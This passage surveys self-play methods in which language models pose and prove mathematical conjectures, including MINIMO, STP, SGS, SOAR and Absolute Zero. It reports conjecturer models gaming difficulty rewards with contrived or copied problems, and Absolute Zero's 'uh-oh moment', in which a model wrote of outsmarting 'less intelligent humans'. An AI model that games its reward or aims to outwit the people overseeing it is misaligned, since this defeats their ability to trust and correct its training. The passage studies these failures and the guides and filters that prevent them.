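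In *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems*, Wang and Deng (2020) got the same guarantee by building new theorems forwards from known ones. Suppose one proof shows that x² = 1 and x > 0 imply x = 1, and another shows that x³ > 0 implies x > 0. Joining them gives a proof that x² = 1 and x³ > 0 imply x = 1. Generating a theorem this way is much easier than proving a given one, because the generator doesn't have to reach a particular theorem.

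Wang and Deng trained their generator to produce theorems resembling human ones, which they assumed would make the best practice, rather than training it on difficulty. The generator learned to imitate the steps of human proofs when these were available. When it had only human statements, it learned by RL, and one version was rewarded for theorems that a second network classified as human-written. They tested the method in Metamath, a formal language with a single rule of inference. Training the prover on 10 million generated theorems as well as the human proofs raised the number of test theorems proved from 557 to 600, out of 2,720. With a generator that combined theorems at random, the prover reached only 565, so imitating human proofs clearly helped. The RL reward made less difference. In a test without human proofs, the prover proved 357 theorems with the trained generator and 346 with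 the random one.

The generator never received the prover's results, so it could not adapt to what the prover had already learned. The next two systems feed the prover's results back to the generator.

### MINIMO: starting from the axioms

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes MINIMO, a system that starts with only the axioms of one area of mathematics. A single small network, with about 8.5 million parameters, writes the conjectures and guides the search for proofs. Its parameters are random at first, so it would produce gibberish if it wrote freely.

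MINIMO uses constrained decoding to prevent malformed statements. As the network writes, a program blocks any continuation that could not lead to a well-formed statement. In arithmetic, for example, the network might begin with an equals sign, which comes first in Peano, MINIMO's formal language. A number has to follow, and under the axioms it can be zero, the successor of a number (the next one up), a sum or a product. After a successor, the program again allows only a number. The statement is complete when both sides of the equation are complete. MINIMO abandons statements that are still unfinished after 150 tokens, which happens less than 10% of the time.

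The finished statements always make sense, but many are false. The rules allow 2 + 1 = 0 as well as 2 + 1 = 3.

MINIMO then searches for a proof of each conjecture. At every point Peano lists a finite number of possible steps, so the network only has to rank them. If the search succeeds, MINIMO measures the difficulty of the conjecture by the probability that its network gives to the proof:

log π(proof) = log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + …,

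where π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability of taking step aᵢ in state sᵢ. A proof of two steps, each with probability 1/2, has probability 1/4. A proof of five steps, each with probability 1/10, has probability 1/100,000, and its conjecture counts as much harder. Poesia and colleagues confirmed that less probable proofs generally take longer to find.

MINIMO labels the hardest 10% of proved statements "hard", the easiest 50% "trivial" and the rest "easy". The network trains on statements together with their labels, and MINIMO then prompts it to generate hard ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes an interesting problem in this sense as one "just on the threshold of solvability". Because the labels compare statements with others from the same period of training, a tenth of the proved statements always count as hard, however good the prover becomes.

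### Learning from failed searches

At the start, MINIMO proves only about 10–20% of its conjectures, which leaves little to train on. It gets more training data from each search by hindsight relabelling, which turns a failed proof of one statement into a successful proof of another. Aristotle similarly uses the subgoals it proves along the way.

Suppose MINIMO has conjectured that 2 + 1 = 0. The search for a proof cannot succeed, but it may apply the axiom that n plus the successor of m is the successor of n + m. Since 1 is the successor of 0, this makes 2 + 1 the successor of 2 + 0. Another axiom reduces 2 + 0 to 2, so the search has proved that 2 + 1 = 3. MINIMO treats this new statement as though it had been the original goal. It deletes the steps that the new proof doesn't need and skips any statement it has seen before. The prover trains on the proof, and the conjecturer trains on the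 statement and its difficulty label. Searches can yield hundreds of new true statements in this way.

Poesia and colleagues ran MINIMO for five rounds of 200 conjectures in each of three areas. Their group theory axioms include commutativity, so the axioms cover only groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The table gives the number of steps in the proofs of MINIMO's own conjectures, leaving out relabelled statements.

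| Area | Average, first round | Average, last round | Longest, first round | Longest, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |
| Group theory | 2.67 | 5.00 | 4 | 9 |

The prover improved along with the conjecturer. Later versions generally assigned higher probabilities to the proofs of new conjectures, including those they had not trained on. They also proved more theorems written by people, none of which had appeared in training. The tests used 35 theorems from Stephen Kleene's logic textbook and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to write proofs in Lean. Only the final version of the arithmetic prover proved that adding m to the successor of n gives the successor of n + m, which requires induction on the right variable.

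Without relabelling, the conjecturer went back to proposing easy statements in all three areas. In arithmetic, the share of conjectures that MINIMO proved then rose sharply, but most of them were trivial, with unnecessary assumptions attached to conclusions such as 0 = 0. With relabelling, the share fell in the later rounds while the prover kept getting better at the Natural Number Game. A high success rate on self-posed problems is therefore poor evidence of a good curriculum.

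MINIMO's harder conjectures were not deep. By the last round, the group theory conjecture with the longest proof read

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))),

where e is the identity, the element that changes nothing when multiplied. Both sides of the conclusion are obviously e, but the proof takes nine steps because each e has to be removed separately. Poesia and colleagues trace the problem to MINIMO's fixed library. It cannot cite a theorem it has proved or introduce a definition, so every proof starts again from the axioms, and the usual way to make a statement harder is to make it longer.

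### STP: barely provable conjectures in Lean

Dong and Ma (2025) used Lean and Isabelle, two widely used proof languages, rather than small axiom systems. Their Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) starts with a language model that already writes formal proofs and uses it as both conjecturer and prover. STP doesn't use constrained decoding, so the model has to learn to write valid statements.

It first learns to conjecture from existing libraries such as Mathlib. Dong and Ma looked for pairs of theorems in the same file whose proofs both use a particular lemma. The model receives the lemma and the first theorem with its proof, and it learns to write the second theorem. Self-play then repeats these steps:

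1. STP takes a dataset statement that it has already proved, the proof, and a lemma used in that proof. The statement is called the seed. Some prompts contain a trivial lemma instead, which leaves the conjecturer free to go in any direction.
2. The conjecturer writes a new statement for each prompt. STP keeps at most as many conjectures as there are unproved statements left in the dataset, so the dataset always gets at least half of the prover's attempts.
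3. The prover writes 32 proofs for each conjecture and each unproved statement, and the proof checker tests them.
4. The prover trains on accepted proofs of problems with a pass rate below 1/2.
5. The conjecturer trains on conjectures that are barely provable, meaning that their pass rate is above 0 but no higher than 1/4. An accepted proof must also use the lemma from the prompt, which keeps the conjecture related to its seed.

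Conjectures that meet these conditions then go through a filter for elegance. STP scores each conjecture c by

E(c) = (length of the shortest accepted proof of c) / (length of c)

and drops the lowest fifth. A statement of 50 characters with a proof of 150 scores 3, while a statement of 200 characters with a proof of 20 scores 0.1. The filter thus removes long-winded statements that turn out to have short proofs.

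The last adjustment is meant to keep the conjectures diverse. In early experiments the conjecturer wrote mostly algebraic manipulations, even from seeds in number theory. STP therefore compares conjectures with the unproved statements in the dataset, using the model's internal representation of each. For every unproved statement, it gives more training weight to the most similar conjecture. Conjectures that are not the closest match for any statement get no weight, and a cap stops a few conjectures from dominating. This keeps the mix of topics close to that of the theorems STP has yet to prove.

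### One round with four conjectures

Suppose the conjecturer writes four statements that would all pass the lemma, elegance and diversity tests. The prover attempts each one 32 times.

| Conjecture | Accepted proofs | Pass rate | Trains the conjecturer | Trains the prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| B | 4 | 1/8 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 16 | 1/2 | No | No |
| D | 32 | 1 | No | No |

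Only B has any effect. C's success rate of 1/2 is too high for the conjecturer, whose limit is 1/4, and for the prover, which trains only on problems with a rate below 1/2. With one fewer accepted proof, C would have trained the prover but not the conjecturer.

After this round, the conjecturer is more likely to write statements like B, and the prover is more likely to prove them. Suppose that several rounds later the pass rates of the same four statements are 1/16, 5/8, 7/8 and 1. A would now train both roles, and B would train neither. The same rule would thus be selecting harder problems. If A were false, though, its pass rate would stay at 0 and the rule would never select it.

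STP's rule is all or nothing, but under Bailey and colleagues' graded reward, B could earn 7/8 in the first round and C could earn 1/2.

Under both rules, the edge of the prover's ability depends on how many attempts it makes. If the prover has a 1% chance of proving a statement in one attempt, it has just over a one in four chance of finding a proof in 32 attempts. STP therefore usually finds no proof of such a statement and treats it as it would a false one.

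### What STP proved

In Dong and Ma's Lean experiment, STP ran for 48 rounds and generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs, a total of 51.3 billion tokens. Its dataset was LeanWorkbook, which has about 89,000 distinct statements translated from ordinary language. Dong and Ma report that STP proved 28.5% of them, compared with 13.1% for the best previous result from expert iteration.

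The earlier result came from a different prover, so the conjectures may not account for the whole difference. But Dong and Ma also ran expert iteration from STP's own starting model, with the same number of attempts per round, and it did much worse. An experiment in Isabelle shows that expert iteration would have had almost nothing to learn from. When STP had proved 11.4% of the dataset, the prover made 2.5 million attempts at the remaining statements and only 131 succeeded, about one in 19,000, but at least 47% of the generated conjectures had an accepted proof.

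A score of 28.5% is also better than it looks, because many LeanWorkbook statements are mistranslated or false. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found that 13 were impossible to prove. They estimated that a perfect prover would score between 38.7% and 68.5%.

They then tested the final model on three benchmarks, with 3,200 attempts per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL is a useful comparison because it started from the same model as STP and then received ordinary RL.

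| Benchmark | Level | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | STP |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | School | 54.9% | 65.0% |
| ProofNet | University | 22.0% | 23.9% |
| PutnamBench | University competition | Not reported | 8 of 644 |

The best earlier result on PutnamBench was 6 problems solved. AlphaProof and Seed-Prover have since far surpassed these scores using much more compute, so the comparison with DeepSeek's model matters more than the scores.

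Part of STP's lead on miniF2F came from giving extra weight, in the second half of the run, to conjectures that resembled the practice problems supplied with miniF2F and ProofNet. A version that trained only on LeanWorkbook, for half as many rounds, scored 61.1% on miniF2F and 23.1% on ProofNet. Training on proofs of the generated conjectures also helped. When Dong and Ma retrained the final model without these proofs, its score with 128 attempts per problem fell from 61.2% to 58.3% on miniF2F and from 19.5% to 17.4% on ProofNet.

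Three conjectures that Dong and Ma picked out from the last round give an idea of what STP writes:

- From the seed 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)², for x between 0 and 1, it conjectured that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. This is harder, but similar techniques prove it.
- From the sum of one particular geometric series, it conjectured the formula for any first term a between 0 and 1. This is a real generalization, although a doesn't need to lie in that range.
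- From the fact that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, it conjectured that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The seed already implies that the remainder is 0.

No mathematician would state the last one, but Dong and Ma suggest that it may still help the model connect algebra with number theory. STP's rules test whether a conjecture is useful practice, and the elegance filter only roughly checks whether it is worth stating. Bailey and colleagues found that in longer runs, conjecturers gradually shift towards contrived problems that teach the prover little if they are rewarded only for difficulty. This is known as conjecturer collapse.

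Dong and Ma wanted an algorithm that could keep improving indefinitely without new data. Unlike AlphaProof's test-time training, STP has no single target theorem whose proof would end the run, and it can keep writing conjectures for as long as people run it. But its training rules only select conjectures and proofs to learn from in each round, and do not combine into a score for the number of theorems proved.

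### Equally hard problems can differ in value

A pass rate measures how hard a problem is, not how much the prover would learn from it. Two conjectures with a pass rate of 1/8 get the same difficulty reward, even if one needs a technique that would help prove many other theorems and the other needs a trick that works only once.

*CompassPlay* (2026) introduces a reward meant to tell them apart. Let g be the gradient of the prover's loss on an accepted proof of the conjecture, and let g_ref be the gradient on a reference proof that represents what the prover should get better at. If the prover takes a small training step of size η on the conjecture, its loss on the reference proof falls by approximately

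η · ⟨g, g_ref⟩,

where the brackets denote the inner product. The inner product also grows with the size of g, so the reward uses only the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A cosine near 1 means that practising on the conjecture should also help with the reference proof.

The Lean experiment used the same 3,323 problems as Bailey and colleagues. The conjecturer received a theorem the prover had already proved, and that theorem's proof served as the reference. This created a loophole, because a copy of the theorem has nearly the same gradient as the original. By round 75, 96% of the conjectures eligible for reward were near-copies. Multiplying the cosine by a measure of how much the conjecture's wording differs from the original kept the share of near-copies below 0.5% for most of the run.

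With that correction, the prover solved as many problems in 93 rounds as it did in 150 with a plain difficulty reward, and it used 40% fewer GPU-hours. By round 150 the totals were close, at 2,031 with the correction and 2,010 with the plain reward. Rewarding only different wording did worse than rewarding difficulty, so the gradients seemed to carry useful information. But each method ran only once, so the lead of 21 problems could easily be chance.

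*CompassPlay* still targets problems at the edge of the prover's ability. A conjecture can earn the new reward only if the prover succeeds in some attempts and fails in others, and the method continues to exclude the easiest problems in each batch.

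## How problem-posing models exploit their reward, and what prevents it

A conjecturer rewarded for difficulty can raise its reward by writing problems that need an idea the prover lacks, or by adding clutter to easy problems. Both lower the pass rate and so earn the same reward, but adding clutter takes less skill. Over a long run, training can therefore favour clutter, which is how conjecturer collapse begins.

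Earlier systems showed signs of exploiting their reward. MINIMO mostly made its conjectures harder by making them longer, and STP needed an elegance filter. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* proposes a measure of conjecture diversity to address the same problem. Bailey and colleagues trained long enough to see a full collapse and tested what prevents it.

### One model in three roles

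Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a guide, a model that judges whether a conjecture is worth practising on. The prover, the conjecturer and the guide all start from the same 7-billion-parameter language model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which its developers had already trained to write Lean proofs. The prover and the conjecturer then train separately, while the guide stays fixed. Each round has five steps:

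1. For every target theorem that the prover has not yet proved, the conjecturer reads the theorem and writes one related statement that should be simpler to prove.
2. The prover makes eight attempts at every target and every new statement, and Lean checks them.
3. The guide compares each new statement with its target and gives it a score.
4. The prover trains on accepted proofs of problems with a pass rate of 1/2 or less.
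5. The conjecturer trains on its own statements, in proportion to the reward each one earned.

The conjecturer's reward for a statement is

R_synth = R_solve × R_guide.

R_solve, the difficulty reward described earlier, is 1 − s for a problem with pass rate s, but it is 0 if the prover never solved the problem or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of its round.

R_guide combines three ratings. Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5. The complexity of the conclusion runs from 0, for a single clear claim, to 4, for a tangle of unrelated clauses. Redundancy is 1 if the statement contains assumptions that its proof doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. The score is

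R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score 0. The highest possible score is 8. Because SGS multiplies the two rewards, a very low score on one cancels a high score on the other. If it added them, a contrived problem could still earn a good reward by being hard.

### A contrived problem with and without the guide

Suppose the target theorem is that a² + b² + c² ≥ a + b + c for all positive numbers a, b and c whose product is 1. The table shows five conjectures a model might write for it. The conjectures, pass rates and ratings are invented, and the example assumes that a conjecture with a pass rate of 1/2 is not among the easiest 30%.

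| Conjecture | Pass rate | R_solve | R_guide | R_synth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful lemma: 3(a² + b² + c²) ≥ (a + b + c)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 3.5 |
| Contrived: a² + b² < 2ab, or c³ = c + 7, or (a + b)² ≥ 4ab, or a + c = 2b | 1/8 | 7/8 | 0 | 0 |
| False: a² ≥ a | 0 | 0 | 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 | 0 |
| Trivial: a² ≥ 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 0 |
| Unrelated: every prime above 3 is one more or one less than a multiple of 6 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 3.5 |

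The lemma provides much of the proof of the target theorem. Since a + b + c is at least 3 when abc = 1, the lemma gives 3(a² + b² + c²) ≥ (a + b + c)² ≥ 3(a + b + c), and dividing by 3 finishes the proof. The contrived statement is true only because its third clause, a standard exercise, always holds. The prover fails when it tries to prove one of the other clauses.

Without the guide, the contrived statement earns a reward of 7/8 and the lemma earns 1/2, so training favours the contrived statement. The guide reverses this by raising the lemma's reward to 3.5 and reducing the contrived statement's to zero. The guide also rates the false conjecture highly, since the target would follow from it immediately, but R_solve removes it because the prover never finds a proof.

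The last row shows a gap in the formula. A tidy theorem unrelated to the target still scores 4 out of 8, and it can earn as much as a useful lemma if it is hard enough. Only excessive complexity brings the guide's score to 0.

Copying the target doesn't help the conjecturer earn reward in SGS, because the prover has not yet proved the target and will probably fail on the copy too. *CompassPlay* rewarded copying because its conjecturer received theorems that the prover had already proved.

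### Results on 3,323 theorems

Bailey and colleagues ran SGS on the same 3,323 theorems they had used to test ordinary RL methods, and compared it with the best of those methods, REINFORCE. They had already removed theorems that other provers could prove easily and many that seemed false.

SGS passed that baseline's fitted ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own fitted ceiling was 7% higher. After 200 rounds, it had also solved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover did with four attempts at each. By then the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and had trained on its successes, so the comparison mainly shows how hard the remaining theorems were.

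SGS solved almost 10% (about 130) of the 1,346 theorems that the RL baseline never solved. This probably overstates its advantage, because SGS had 8 million generations (pieces of text written by the models) and the baseline had 4 million. The baseline also scores zero on these theorems by definition, but a second run would probably have solved a few by chance. Still, SGS made steady progress on them from the start of the run, including the period when both methods had used the same amount of computing. It also overtook STP on the full set of theorems after about a million generations.

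If the conjectures help with their targets, the prover should be learning from them shortly before it proves the targets. Bailey and colleagues checked this for the last 300 theorems that SGS proved. The closer the prover came to proving a theorem, the more often that theorem's conjecture was suitable for training. However, the prover was also improving overall, and a stronger prover can solve more conjectures whether or not they are relevant.

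### What each part contributes

Bailey and colleagues then ran versions of SGS with parts removed.

| Version | Conjecturer reads a target | Guide | Conjecturer trains | Theorems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most |
| No guide | Yes | No | Yes | Slightly fewer |
| Frozen conjecturer | Yes | No | No | Fewer again, but more than plain RL |
| No target | No | No | Yes | No more than plain RL |

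Without the guide, the conjecturer collapsed, and eventually more than 80% of its conjectures had conclusions made of clauses joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the target theorems. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. The proof of one target, a theorem about the sides of a triangle, has to consider different cases. In round 195, the full version of SGS wrote a related problem that assumed an order for the side lengths, which one of those cases would need. The version without the guide wrote a convoluted string of alternatives for the same theorem.

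The collapse gave the prover more problems to train on, since it could solve many more of the contrived conjectures, but it proved fewer targets. The number of solvable problems is therefore a poor measure of a curriculum, as MINIMO's success rate was.

But removing the guide lowered the fitted ceiling by only 1.6 percentage points, from 67.1% to 65.5%. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling typically varied by 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. Leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered the ceiling by 1.6%, about as much as removing the guide did. The better evidence for the guide is that the full version was ahead at every point in the actual run. The contrived problems seem to have mostly wasted the prover's time, without damaging what it had already learned.

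Showing the conjecturer a target made a larger difference. In the version with no target, a fixed prompt asked for an "interesting and mathematically meaningful" theorem in a random area of mathematics. The conjecturer learned to write many problems that were hard for the prover, but they didn't help it prove the targets. The version without the guide had the same reward, but its conjecturer read an unproved theorem before writing. This version did much better. *GASP*, a paper on models that write code, likewise ties practice problems to real problems that are hard for the model, on the grounds that many hard problems are neither interesting nor informative.

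Another way to stop a conjecturer from exploiting its reward is not to train it. AlphaProof, for example, generates its variants with a fixed model. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the frozen conjecturer helped at first, but the prover soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote. Fewer of its conjectures were then useful, and the method gradually became plain RL again. Even the trained conjecturer that collapsed did better than the frozen one, so in this experiment the benefit of adapting to the prover outweighed the harm from an imperfect reward.

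### When the prover loses its variety

A conjecturer can also fail because of how the prover trains. Suppose the prover tries two approaches to a problem equally often, and only one works. Its pass rate is about 1/2, so the conjecturer can earn a reward for the problem. If training leads the prover to use only one approach, its pass rate becomes 0 or 1, and the conjecturer earns nothing either way.

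Bailey and colleagues saw this when they trained the prover with CISPO, the RL method that had done worst on the fixed list because the prover's output lost variety. Most pass rates moved to 0 or 1, which left the conjecturer with almost no reward to learn from. SGS with CISPO had essentially the same solve rate as CISPO alone, even though the guide was working normally.

With REINFORCE, the prover's output stayed varied and the conjecturer learned to write problems with a wide range of pass rates. Variety had slowly declined when the prover trained with REINFORCE on the fixed list alone, so Bailey and colleagues suggest that the new problems helped preserve it. They don't rule out methods like CISPO but think these would need an extra term in the objective, such as a reward for varied output or a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

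### Why a correct proof checker is not enough

All the proofs that earned reward for the contrived conjectures were valid. Lean accepted them because they proved exactly what the conjectures stated. A more reliable checker would have made no difference, since the conjecturer was exploiting the reward through the problems it posed.

A checker can keep a model's accuracy from collapsing during self-play on code. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short Python programs and predict their output. A filter ran each program twice and admitted it to training only if it worked and gave the same output both times. With the filter, the model's accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when its predictions were rewarded only for agreeing with its other answers. Accuracy fell below 1% without the filter, under every reward they tried. Many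 of the programs admitted to training then gave different outputs from run to run, so even a reward based on the real output provided little useful information.

Pu and colleagues conclude that stability depends more on filtering the problems than on designing the reward. They also tested a small artificial language whose programs always give a single definite output. In that language, a prediction reward based on the true output no longer caused a collapse when they removed the filter. Lean already does much of what their filter does, because it rejects malformed statements and normally gives the same verdict on a proof each time.

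Their result is compatible with the collapse in SGS because the two failures are different. In the Python experiment, the model lost an ability it started with because the answers it learned from were unreliable. In the Lean experiment, the prover learned from correct proofs and kept improving, but many of the problems had little to do with what people wanted it to prove.

### Where the guide's standards come from

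The method is called "self-guidance" because the guide is a copy of the model it guides, but people decided what the guide should look for. Bailey and colleagues did a long test run, read the conjectures, identified their flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalize them. One rule gives a score of 0 to conjectures with several unrelated "or" clauses, the same kind of clutter that the unguided conjecturer produced.

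After its heavy training on Lean, the original model followed ordinary instructions badly, and as the guide it gave ratings in the required format only 54.7% of the time. Bailey and colleagues raised this to over 99% by training the guide on 2,048 sample reviews written by GPT-4.1 mini.

A rubric built this way covers the flaws that people have already seen. A conjecturer trained for longer might produce conjectures with other flaws, like the tidy but unrelated theorems in the example above. The guide's average score started high and stayed high during the SGS run, but a conjecturer that had learned to exploit the guide would also score well. The conjectures also stayed about as long as the target theorems, with a similar share of "or" clauses, and the prover kept proving new targets, which is more reassuring.

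Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because what makes a useful stepping stone will change as the prover improves. They suggest training the guide as well, for example to rate conjectures highly if the prover solved their target problems soon afterwards, which would base its standards partly on measured results.

### Rewarding measured progress

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes SOAR, a method in which a teacher model writes practice problems and a student model trains on them. The teacher earns reward only for the student's measured improvement on a separate set of hard problems, which the teacher never sees.

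Both models were copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters. They worked in ordinary language, without a proof checker, and the teacher supplied an answer with each problem. The hard problems came from math contest collections, and the original model had failed all 128 attempts at each one.

The teacher writes problems in sets of 64. For each set, a copy of the student trains on the problems for ten short steps and then attempts a sample of 64 hard problems. The teacher's reward for the set X is

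R(X) = share of hard problems solved after training on X − share solved before.

This measure is noisy because one extra solution among 64 problems changes it by about 0.016. SOAR therefore repeats the student's training four times and averages the results. The student then returns to its earlier parameters, unless the average reward over recent steps is above 0.01. In that case, a trained student becomes the new starting point, and the teacher has to find problems that improve it further.

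For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained other teachers with a difficulty reward, equal to 1 minus the student's pass rate on any problem the student could solve at all. They then trained new students on hard problems and practice problems from each source. The table gives the share of unseen hard problems that these students solved at least once in 32 attempts. MATH and HARP are two of the contest collections.

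| Extra practice problems | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| 128 from a teacher rewarded for difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| 128 from a teacher rewarded for progress | 19.1% | 11.2% |
| The sets that had produced a new starting student | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| 6,750 problems written by people | 22.0% | 16.2% |

Giving the student four times as many attempts at each hard problem during training, without extra practice problems, raised the MATH score only to 12.4%. The improvement therefore came mostly from the practice problems, although problems written by people were still better.

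Rewarding measured progress worked better than rewarding difficulty on both collections, but results varied widely between runs, especially with the difficulty reward. One of the three teachers trained with that reward collapsed, and students trained on its problems made little or no progress. Three teachers are too few to show how often this happens. On a third collection, OlympiadBench, which neither kind of teacher had trained for, the progress-rewarded teachers trained on MATH did no better than the difficulty-rewarded ones.

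The teachers differed most clearly in the variety of their problems. Sundaram and colleagues measured this with a score that estimates how many distinct ideas a set of 128 problems contains. The original model scored 34.9, the progress-rewarded teachers 32.0 and 34.7, and the difficulty-rewarded teachers 10.8. The difficulty reward rose smoothly during training while variety fell, so someone watching only the reward would have seen nothing wrong.

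The difficulty-rewarded teachers also made fewer mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers correct for 55.5% of their problems, compared with 32.8% of the problems in the sets that had produced a new starting student. Correctness was again a poor guide to usefulness, as the less accurate problems taught more, probably because they were more varied.

### The cost of measuring progress

SOAR needs a lot of compute because the teacher receives no reward until several students have trained. Each full run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, even though the models were small. *CompassPlay* includes a version of SOAR for self-play on code. Its 20 teacher steps took 109 GPU-hours, and the model ended up less accurate than when it started. That was a single run with a tenth as many steps as the original and several changes to the method, so it is better evidence of how much compute SOAR needs than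 of how well it works.

The gradient reward in *CompassPlay* estimates the same kind of progress with less computation, because it predicts the effect of a training step without performing it. In its coding experiment, the reference consisted of 32 mathematics problems that the conjecturer never saw and so could not copy. Average accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than with a difficulty reward. Sundaram and colleagues also kept example problems out of the teacher's prompt, after the teacher often just copied them in early trials.

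Rewarding measured progress also gives the teacher nothing to learn from when no set of practice problems helps the student solve even one more hard problem, because every set then earns about the same reward. The teacher now faces the same sparse-reward problem as the student. The guide in SGS can still rate a promising lemma above a useless one, although its rating is only a judgement and may be wrong.

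Both methods depend on problems that people chose. SOAR needs hard problems to measure progress, and SGS needs a target to rate relevance. SGS also generates conjectures only for targets that the prover has not yet proved, so it would stop generating them if the prover proved all 3,323 theorems.

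## Self-play in mathematics without a formal proof checker

A conjecturer that writes in Lean only has to supply a statement, because Lean can check any proof the prover finds. A model that poses problems in ordinary language also needs an answer key. If it asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3, the system has to establish that the answer is 67 before it can reward a solver (the model that answers, in place of a prover) for giving it. SOAR's teacher wrote its own answers, which were often wrong. Other systems run a program to get the answer, or take a vote among the solver's attempts.

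### Running a program to get the answer

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model to pose and solve puzzles about short Python programs. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. Take a program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. It can produce three kinds of puzzle:

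- Deduction: given the program and [1, 2, 3], predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output 12, find an input that produces it. The list [6] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 3].
- Induction: given a description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, write the program. It also has to work on pairs that the solver hasn't seen.

Python computes the correct output, so the model never has to state it. The system runs each new program twice and rejects it if it crashes, gives different outputs or uses a forbidden package.

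Let s be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The model earns 1 − s for posing the puzzle, or 0 if s is 0 or 1. This is almost the same as Bailey and colleagues' difficulty reward, but lacks the rule that excludes the easiest problems. The model also earns 1 for each correct answer it gives as a solver and receives a penalty for each wrong one.

Training began with one program, which returns its input unchanged, and used no mathematics problems. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter coding model improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on average across six mathematics benchmarks, and from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems written by people.

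Learning to pose puzzles contributed little to these gains. When Zhao and colleagues trained a general 7-billion-parameter model only to solve puzzles, its combined average was 45.4%, compared with 46.8% when they also trained it to pose them. They also found that the programs in the puzzles tended to be slightly more convoluted than equivalent programs the solver wrote, a mild version of the clutter seen in Lean self-play.

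Running a program shows only what it does on the inputs tested. Python can count the multiples of 2 or 3 up to 100, but no number of such counts proves a formula for every n. Absolute Zero therefore trains its model on computation, and its mathematics scores measure how well that training transfers to mathematics.

### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues also trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and flagged some of its reasoning as a safety concern. In their published example, from training step 132, the model was posing a puzzle. It wrote that it should design a ludicrously convoluted function whose output would be extremely hard to work out, in order to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment". They report several instances from this model, describe them as occasional, and conclude that such systems still need oversight.

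The model's instructions explain much of the passage. They call for a program that requires deep reasoning, describe the puzzle as an IQ test for a "test subject" and list difficulty among the grading criteria. The reward is also highest for puzzles the solver rarely solves. Outsmarting whoever receives the puzzle is therefore close to the assigned task.

The remark about less intelligent humans goes beyond the instructions, but one sample can't show where it came from. The original Llama model might write similar things when given the same prompt. To attribute the remark to self-play, researchers would have to sample the original and trained models many times and compare how often such remarks appear. A higher rate after training would show a change in what the model writes when posing puzzles, but not that the model had a lasting goal, or how it would behave if it could do more than write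 programs and answers.

### Letting the solver vote

Majority voting can provide a training reward without a program or a proof. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used it to train models on benchmark questions without the official answers. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, but TTRL doesn't generate variants of the questions as AlphaProof's method does. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't.

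Training on majority-vote answers raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a contest for American school students, from 12.9% to 40.2%. On another benchmark, MATH-500, the method worked nearly as well as training with the official answers. The final models outperformed the original models' majority votes, which had supplied the first answer keys. As a model improves, its votes become more accurate, so the keys improve too.

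The danger is that many attempts make the same mistake. Suppose the problem is to count the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 3. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3. Adding them gives 83, which counts the 16 multiples of 6 twice, so the correct answer is 83 − 16 = 67. The table shows two invented sets of ten attempts, and in both, 83 becomes the answer key.

| Answers | Wrong answers that earn 1 | Correct answers that earn 0 | Attempts with the right reward |
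|---|---|---|---|
| 83 five times, 67 three times, two other answers once each | 5 | 3 | 2 of 10 |
| 83 twice, 67 once, seven other answers once each | 2 | 1 | 7 of 10 |

In the first set, training makes the shared mistake more common and the correct answer rarer. The second set does less harm because most of its wrong answers also differ from the wrong key, so they correctly receive a 0.

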